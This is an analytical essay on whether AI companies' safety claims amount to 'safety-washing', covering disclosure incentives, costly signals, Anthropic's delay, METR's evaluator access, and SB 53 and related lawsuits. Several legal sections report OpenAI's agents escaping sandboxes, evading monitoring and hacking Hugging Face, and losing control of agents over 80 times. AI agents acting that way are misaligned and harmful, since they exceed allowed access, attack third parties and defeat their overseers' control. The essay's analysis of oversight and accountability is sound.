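Companies that disclose more also give the experts more to criticise. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its own staff's use of a model, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The experts rightly counted this as a weakness. Other companies may do the same or worse, but the *Index* can't show it because they did not tell the Institute when their staff started using a model.

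## Can a company ever clear itself of the charge?

A company can't prove that it isn't safety-washing, because most of the proof would have to come from its own records and statements, which its critics already distrust. Some defenders of the companies go further and object that nothing a company does could count in its favour. They say critics call a safety plan marketing if a company publishes one and call the company negligent if it doesn't, so the public could learn nothing about a company from the charge.

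The objection is especially strong in AI because nobody knows the right way to make advanced systems safe. A commenter on Vaintrob's post expected companies to safety-wash, since it is always easier to advertise a virtue than to practise it, but feared that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who preferred a different approach. Vaintrob replied that she didn't want more bludgeons, but she still wanted to distinguish people who try to make chatbots less sexist because they care about sexism from people who do it because preventing catastrophe looks too hard and then call it "safety".

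The commenter answered with a harder case, that of a researcher who has studied the arguments about extinction, finds them flimsy, and directs a team to prevent nearer dangers from existing systems. The researcher is making AI safer and says so, but someone who worries mainly about extinction might still call it safety-washing. The accusation would be wrong, because the researcher gives nobody a false impression. The commenter, who shared the researcher's opinion, agreed with Vaintrob that a narrower term such as "existential safety" would clear up much of the confusion.

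Broad accusations are also hard to answer. Mikhail Samin published a post arguing that Anthropic and its leaders are untrustworthy. A commenter accepted that Anthropic had done "various shady things", but objected that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard, such as how other AI companies behave. Samin had written, for example, that Anthropic was now just as focused on commercialising its products. The commenter replied that Anthropic and OpenAI might differ greatly in the staff, executive time and computing power they devote to this, and could not tell whether Samin had looked into any of it.

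Samin replied that a system with many parts can be untrustworthy as a whole, and offered to correct any detail he got wrong. Another reader considered the complaint a distraction, because the post listed explicit statements that Anthropic had made and then violated. Anthropic could answer each of those with a document or a date, but it can't answer the overall verdict until somebody says how many of them it would have to explain. The commenter conceded, though, that demanding this much precision makes criticism harder to write.

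### What publication and silence can show

A critic who counts both publication and silence as evidence of safety-washing makes an arithmetic mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies have told the public they take safety seriously, and half of them are safety-washing. Of the sincere companies, 80 per cent then publish a detailed framework. Only 60 per cent of the safety-washing companies do, because writing one takes work and gives critics something to check.

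| | Publishes a framework | Stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Washing | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Before knowing whether a company has published, a reader should put the probability of washing at 50 per cent. If the company publishes, the probability falls to 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 per cent. If it stays silent, the probability rises to 20 ÷ 30, or about 67 per cent. The average of these two results, weighted by how often each happens, is the original 50 per cent: (0.7 × 0.43) + (0.3 × 0.67) = 0.5.

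This holds for any figures. If W means that the company is washing and E is any piece of evidence, then

P(W) = P(W | E) × P(E) + P(W | not E) × P(not E).

The starting probability of washing is an average of the probabilities after publication and after silence, so those can't both be higher than it. A critic may believe that washing companies publish more often than sincere ones, perhaps because they need the publicity more. Swapping the 60 and the 80 gives a 57 per cent probability of washing after publication and 33 per cent after silence. That view is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to think better of a company that publishes nothing.

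The rule also limits how much a critic can learn from something expected. If 95 per cent of companies publish a safety framework, a critic who raises the probability that the charge is true from 50 to 51 per cent when a company publishes one would have to lower it to 31 per cent if the company published nothing, and few critics would accept that reduction.

However, a critic can consistently say "marketing" about one company and "negligence" about another, because these are different charges. A company that has said nothing about safety anywhere may be careless, but it isn't safety-washing. Suppose the 100 companies had made no earlier statements, and half of them were careless. With the same publication rates, 30 careless companies would publish reassuring frameworks and 20 would publish nothing. Publication would raise the probability that a company is safety-washing from 30 per cent to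 43, because only a company that publishes can be guilty of it, but would lower the probability that it is careless from 50 per cent to 43. A critic who makes both complaints must therefore admit that the company that published is less likely to be careless.

The defenders' objection also fails against a critic who says in advance what would count in a company's favour. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine, and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". A real delay would be evidence against his claim. In September Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that some temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" and for companies to use the time to add preventative controls.

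Another critic got much of what he had asked for. An Anthropic employee had written online that third-party auditing felt like a "fabricated option", because he knew of nobody who could do it. The critic replied that Anthropic could share models with METR before release, give it better access, and let it publish its findings. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR far more access and agreed to let it publish. Critics may now ask for more, but anyone who asked for these changes should think somewhat better of Anthropic for making them.

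### Costly signals

Critics are right to give a company little credit for a document that any company could write. A company deserves more credit for a costly signal, which is an act it would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that such a signal carries information because those who care less about an issue are unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires.

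Suppose, using invented figures, that a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to any company because it brings better recruits and friendlier legislators. A web page about safety costs $1 million, so every company publishes one. Delaying a model costs $300 million in lost business. A company that is only safety-washing won't delay, because it would lose $300 million to gain $100 million. A sincere company will, because it also values the extra safety at, say, $250 million, which brings its total benefit to $350 million.

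If B is the value of being believed, C the cost of the act, and V the value that a sincere company places on the safety gained, the act separates the two kinds of company when

B < C < B + V.

This can fail in three ways:

- **The act is too cheap.** If the delay costs only $80 million because the company's computers were busy with other work, a washing company will delay too.
- **The reward is too large.** If being believed would secure a law worth $400 million, a washing company will pay the full $300 million.
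- **The act is too expensive.** If the delay costs $500 million, even the sincere company won't do it, so a failure to delay is no evidence against it.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The brief distinguishes four kinds of cost, and each has a weakness as evidence of a company's sincerity:

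| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in the brief | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On backing down | A public commitment to test models | Nobody may punish the retreat |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | The company may have wanted them anyway |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | The company may be able to stop |
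| Reducible costs | At the start, with some recovered later | Investment in more interpretable models | The investment may pay for itself |

Anthropic's original promise to pause was a case of tying hands, since breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Anthropic took the promise back in 2026 and its reputation suffered somewhat, but its framework still got the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a few months later. Another company might reasonably conclude that it could break such a promise without much harm to itself.

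Anthropic's strategy makes it harder to infer its motives from its practices. In the November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit and so push its competitors to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, good practices spread because they help companies compete, and the public is safer as a result. But a company that was safety-washing would adopt the same practices for the same advantage, so the better the strategy works, the less anyone can infer about motives from them.

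### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November looks like the kind of act that requires a company to give something up. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

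He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pause in the summer is weaker evidence of sincerity. Altman said that a security breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most companies would stop to look for the fault after such a breach, whether or not they cared about safety.

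*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project estimates Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

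Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was describing a commercial race and Lifland the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic might make a real sacrifice by releasing a product six weeks late and losing customers to OpenAI, yet do little good because the field as a whole loses hardly any time. The charge of safety-washing depends more on how much Anthropic loses, while the public's protection depends more on the two or three days of delay to the field.

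Outsiders don't know what the delay cost Anthropic. A commenter called Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether there was any way to know if the delay was safety-washing. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. In that case the pause would be part of the normal cycle, and C in the formula would be close to zero.

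An announced delay is much stronger evidence against safety-washing if it was expensive for the company. Suppose that 30 per cent of sincere companies would announce such a delay. If it were expensive, perhaps 10 per cent of safety-washing companies would do the same, and the announcement would lower the probability that a company is safety-washing from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. If it cost almost nothing, perhaps 25 per cent of them would, and the probability would fall only to about 45 per cent. Anthropic could help establish the cost by letting an evaluator compare its training schedule from before the decision to delay with its computing records since.

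Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. This argument is stronger here than it was for biased research, because many employees would know whether a large training run had started, and nobody could start one by gradually deceiving themselves.

Someone else noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats, and suspected a "fake out". But Congress will still be sitting in February and could notice then if nothing had changed. Afterimage, a commenter who trusted the announcement, raised a more worrying possibility. They thought Amodei wouldn't fake a pause now, because he would lose Anthropic's reputation for very little, but might do so within a few months of superintelligence. If so, the fact that Anthropic keeps small promises today reveals little about how it would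 behave when it had the most to gain from breaking one.

RogerDearnaley thought the delay was only one of several sacrifices in the essay. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety. This is arguably a better signal than the delay, since Anthropic goes without their work on its models for as long as they stay in safety, and outsiders can ask how many have moved.

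He also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop while its rivals continued. Suppose AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Then a sincere company would make a catastrophe more likely by stopping alone. A sincere company that believed those figures would refuse to pause, but so would one that was safety-washing, so the refusal is poor evidence against Anthropic. However, the figures are invented, and a company has an obvious motive to believe its competitors are more dangerous than it is.

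Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones has drawn more scorn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that this offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when he needs to stop. Häggström now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

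Lifland viewed the 14-day wait more favorably than the training delay. The model predicted that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland called this non-negligible and thought it useful practice. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

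Anthropic is therefore doing between a sixth and a quarter of what it asks the government to demand of everyone. That is consistent with safety-washing, but also with a sincere fear that waiting longer would only help competitors. Häggström objects that the measures are too weak, as does Lifland, who would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei could be completely sincere and still be developing AI much too fast.

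### METR's access to Anthropic

A company's sacrifices for safety are much more convincing if someone outside the company can check them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some information might help criminals or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence on the public's behalf.

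*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

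METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed, as far as it was able, which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

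For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas in October it had described only narrow categories. The assessment may have had its own terms. But anyone who had read only the October announcement would have expected to see more of the evidence, and the company could easily explain the difference.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want details of how AI speeds up research. But readers who didn't trust Anthropic's account of its own risks must now trust METR's account of evidence they can't see, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

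METR's published reviews suggest that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and other problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August report. METR had seen a private version of that report and much other non-public data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

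An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either criticism. But neither review tested what METR would do if it thought the company should stop. Mild criticism also makes an evaluator look more credible, which helps the company whenever the evaluator agrees with it.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

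By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial conditions, but it still depends on Anthropic for access, without which six embedded researchers would have nothing to assess.

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes this case against evaluation groups in general. Companies decide whether evaluators get access, when they get it and what they may disclose. He quotes METR's chief executive as saying that its earlier work had not provided "meaningful oversight", partly because non-disclosure agreements left METR without formal permission to raise the alarm. Insiders had told him they couldn't criticise a company publicly without losing access. Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR's chief executive, for example, had worked at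 both OpenAI and DeepMind.

More broadly, Alfour thinks that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company may carry on until somebody shows that its system is dangerous, when it should have to show beforehand that the system is safe. He also argues that evaluations accomplish little unless a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked or postponed a release.

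People who replied to Alfour disputed several of these points. One said that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped get such rules passed. Another argued that lawmakers would find it easier to require inspections if competent inspectors already existed. One commenter noted that regulators and banks also exchange staff, since few people understand finance well enough to supervise it. He thought critics should judge what evaluators do, though he accepted that fear of losing access was a real problem.

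Alfour answered that companies hide and delay information about their conduct, so outsiders have to use evidence that is harder to fake, such as who worked with whom. Personal ties are evidence, but they are the same whether METR praises a report or rejects one, so they can't explain why METR rejected the one in February. A record of published disagreements is more informative, and will become more so if METR ever reports something that would force Anthropic to hold back a model.

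The dependence on access is harder to answer. Anthropic's October terms remove one of the old constraints, the veto, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic can still end it. If it did so after an unfavourable report, people could infer that the report was the reason. That risk to Anthropic's reputation gives METR some protection, though probably less than a law would.

METR has worried about being used in this way. Explaining an earlier post, a staff member wrote that the group didn't want to "accidentally safety-wash" by letting people believe it had official oversight of all the companies and would warn the public of anything seriously concerning. An evaluator can tell readers whether a company's public report matches the private evidence, which helps them judge how likely safety-washing is, but it can't certify that the company is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute says it does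 not aim to designate any system as "safe".

### Does the accusation discourage disclosure?

Critics can stop a company from misleading the public and still not get it to tell the truth. Suppose a company has one flattering test result and one alarming one. To use invented figures, say it gains 5 points of goodwill by publishing the flattering result and loses 8 by publishing the alarming one. If nobody is watching, it will publish only the flattering result.

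Now suppose that critics catch selective publication half the time, and that the company loses 12 points when they do. Publishing only the flattering result is then worth 5 − (0.5 × 12) = −1 on average. Publishing both results is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and publishing neither is worth 0, so the company publishes neither. The critics have stopped the safety-washing, but the public learns nothing about either test.

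A company whose alarming result would cost it only 2 points reacts differently. It can gain 3 points by publishing both results, so the same critics make it more honest. But if they also attack companies that publish everything, at a cost of 4 points, this company drops to −1 and falls silent too:

| What critics do | Best choice if the alarming result costs 8 | Best choice if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
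| Nothing | Publish only the flattering result | Publish only the flattering result |
| Punish selective publication | Publish nothing | Publish both |
| Also attack full publication | Publish nothing | Publish nothing |

Penalising silence isn't enough to fix this. If the first company lost 4 points for staying silent, it would go back to publishing only the flattering result, at −1. But if embedded evaluators also raised the chance of exposure to 80 per cent, selective publication would be worth 5 − (0.8 × 12) = −4.6. Publishing both results, at −3, would then be its best option. So a legal duty to publish works better when embedded evaluators can see what the company left out.

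Hostile criticism may discourage company staff from speaking. An Anthropic employee who often joined online discussions called it "absolutely exhausting". He wrote that people who misremember something get treated as liars, and that he understood why many of his colleagues stayed away. He kept taking part because he occasionally found useful ideas there. This is one person's experience, and a reader who asked for examples of such treatment got only one, which was doubtful.

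The example concerned a widespread belief that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capability. The person who raised it said the company had made no such commitment and people had misinterpreted what it told them. Another reader replied that an investor and a researcher both said Amodei had told them privately that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, though people disagreed about whether this amounted to a commitment. If Anthropic had published its position at the time, it could now point to the text, so silence can leave a company more exposed to accusations.

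Critics can also praise a company for publishing a plan they disagree with. When OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with the plan, which they described as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the post on their behalf, explained that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies. He challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. He said they could leave out sensitive details but needed to offer more than a promise to be conscientious once they had built AGI.

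Yudkowsky's impression was that neither of the other two companies had a plan. He and Soares were consistent in the way the probability rule requires, since they gave OpenAI credit for publishing and counted its competitors' silence against them. They also judged OpenAI's openness separately from whether its plan would work.

Some readers thought Bensinger should have shown the companies a draft first, which might have corrected a mistake about Anthropic or DeepMind before it spread. Another reader, who had interviewed many people who wrote about such organisations, objected that expecting critics to share drafts had already "prevented important things from being said", because it doubled or tripled the work of publishing criticism.

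Bensinger offered to edit the post and publicise any reply from Anthropic or DeepMind, especially if it showed that he and his colleagues were wrong about the missing plans. He added that in that case people should trust his and his colleagues' judgement less.

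## Can courts and regulators decide whether a safety claim is misleading?

A court can't rule that a company is safety-washing, because no American law uses the term. It can rule that a particular statement misled people, and it can order the company to hand over records that critics never see. Most American law on misleading statements depends on some or all of these questions:

1. Did the company make a statement of fact to customers, investors or the public?
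2. Was it false, or accurate but misleading because of what it left out?
3. Was it material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision?
4. Did anyone rely on it?

Suppose a company tells customers that it tests its models only on computers with no connection to the internet. This is a factual claim that could be checked against network records. It would matter to a hospital deciding whether to give the company's agents access to patient files, and if the hospital read the claim before signing a contract, it probably relied on it. A court or regulator could assess all of this without knowing how the chief executive felt about safety.

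Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Someone who initially gives the claim a one-in-four chance would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 3 to meet that standard.

### When intent matters

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Many state laws work similarly, including California's Unfair Competition Law.

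Only some securities laws require proof of intent. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, requires proof that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that investors must also allege facts that make intent at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, or their case will be dismissed before the company has to produce its records. A critic who could show only that a company's mistakes worked in its favor would probably lose under this rule.

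Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares, is much stricter. Investors can hold the company liable for a material error in that statement even if the error was innocent. Anthropic therefore had good reason to describe its safeguards more cautiously in its prospectus than in an essay.

| Law | Must the company have meant to mislead? | Must somebody have relied on the statement? |
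|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | No | No |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | No | Only in private suits over misleading statements |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | No |
| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or have been reckless | Yes in private suits, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
| Registration statements, section 11 | No | Usually not |

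Statements of opinion are harder to challenge than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that had never tested its safeguards would therefore take a risk by writing "We believe our safeguards are adequate." OpenAI's view that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex "will be challenging" is easier to defend, because the company published the testers' successes in the same document.

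### Puffery

Courts treat some reassuring statements as "puffery," which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it as fact, and they generally do not hold companies liable for it. One example is a café's boast that it serves the best coffee in the world.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors accused a health insurer of advertising its integrity and its efforts to follow the rules while seriously breaking them. A federal appeals court called the statements in the insurer's code of ethics "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and ruled for the company. But in 2012, after an explosion in a Massey Energy mine had killed 29 people, a federal judge let a case against that company go ahead. Investors said it had published false accident rates.

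The vagueness that critics treat as a sign of safety-washing can protect a company in court. A plaintiff would find very little to disprove in "We are deeply committed to safety," whereas anyone could compare xAI's numerical limit on lying with the test result. A careful lawyer would prefer the vague wording whether or not the company was sincere.

But a company that defends a statement as puffery is arguing that no reasonable person would have relied on it, so it will have trouble offering the same statement to legislators as a reason to trust it. Context can also turn a vague word into a factual claim. "Safe" may be puffery on a billboard, but it probably isn't when a customer has asked whether a known fault has been fixed.

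### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is the closest thing in the state to a law against safety-washing. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the main duties are these:

- **Framework:** A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it.
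- **Changes:** If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **New models:** When it releases a frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Statements:** No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer may not make one about whether it follows its framework.

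The duty to justify changes would have applied to xAI and Google DeepMind, which both weakened their frameworks without explanation in 2025, before the law took effect. A company can still weaken a promise, but it must now give a reason that critics can examine.

The ban on misleading statements has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions, so it could still be liable for a claim its staff honestly believed if commercial pressure had gradually persuaded them of something no reasonable expert would believe.

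However, it covers only catastrophic risks. These must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It would not normally cover a false claim about how a chatbot affects teenagers.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

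The law also leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so a thin framework, like the one Gallagher criticised Anthropic for, carries the least legal risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. It lists how much detail to require in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. If the state requires more detail, a thin framework will no longer be the safest option legally.

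A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The required reports limit how silent a large developer can be, and the exception protects reasonable warnings that turn out to be wrong. But the law doesn't require chief executives to write essays or give interviews, and a cautious lawyer might well advise against both.

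As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have brought an enforcement action under SB 53, though people have alleged violations. In September the Midas Project, which had already accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to for its latest models, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A judge could settle a dispute like that by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published.

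California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the best-known incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a company that loses control of a model has to report it as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm, such as more than $1 billion in property damage. The law makes a narrow exception for models that deceive their developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

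### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

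The older law may also be more expensive for OpenAI. It allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading message as a separate violation. If a court did that and, hypothetically, 100,000 people had received the message, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

The state alleges that two of OpenAI's public assurances in particular were misleading. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models robustly, and that it tested them in secure research environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. The state says that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI, by its own account, found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

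This is the charge of safety-washing in legal form, since it alleges that OpenAI gave an impression of strict control that its conduct did not match. The claim about monitoring looks easier to test than the one about sandboxes, because logs would record who was watching the agents and what they saw. An escape does not prove that a sandbox was weaker than OpenAI had described, because even a well-built one can have an unknown fault. OpenAI could also argue that "robust" is puffery.

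The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escapes in the weeks before the attack. A critic arguing about bad faith would need to know which it was, since ignoring the signs would suggest deceit, while missing them would suggest carelessness. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California doesn't have to choose, because customers could be misled either way.

The case also shows what an investigation can add and what can hinder it. California opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI then admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also complains that the company responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted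 messages. No court has tested these allegations yet.

### Eight states and ChatGPT

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and that OpenAI had deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, described the alleged deception most directly in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026): "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice." She added that it was encouraging people to hurt others and coaching them to commit suicide. Her summary does not identify a particular sentence by OpenAI, and the exact words will matter. OpenAI could defend a general claim that ChatGPT is safe as puffery, but a court could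 check ChatGPT's conversations to test a claim that it refuses to discuss methods of suicide with teenagers.

Other allegations concern ChatGPT's behavior rather than OpenAI's statements about it. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Consumer-protection laws often ban unfair conduct as well as deception, so a state could win on an allegation like this without proving that OpenAI misled anyone.

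OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, but accepted that "no system can be perfect". It also told the Associated Press that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

The states' allegation is about vulnerable users, so the averages don't rebut it. If 99 teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent five hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The controls are better evidence for OpenAI, although a court would want to know how well they work. The term "industry-leading" might itself be puffery.

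These cases may end without a ruling. In August, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, Levy reports. Such a settlement can change a company's conduct, but it usually does not determine whether the company's earlier statements were misleading.

### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, but declined to say more (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). By 15 October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026).

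The FTC has not publicly named any statement that it considers deceptive, so the investigation is not yet evidence that either company made one. The agency's demands for documents may matter more than any suspicions it has. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarising a CBS report, says that the agency also plans to request information from METR, which has seen evidence about Anthropic that the company redacted from the published assessment. A federal agency is much better placed than a reader to ask for that evidence.

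### Warnings as evidence

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Their case takes the opposite approach to California's. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups quote the companies' warnings and accept them as true: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's share registration, in which the company warned that the whole insurance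 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The groups argue that companies that believe this and have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm are breaking the law by carrying on. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone having been deceived. The two lawsuits are compatible, because a company can be right about the danger and still exaggerate its precautions. California uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack.

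A warning such as Amodei's 25 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an opinion about the future and quoting it in court doesn't make it more accurate. The groups will need other support for the companies' fears, and they say that science and independent experts provide it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

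If the groups win, companies will learn that candour about danger can be used to shut them down. A developer that had never mentioned extinction would have given the groups less to quote, even if its AI were just as dangerous.

### What a court can settle

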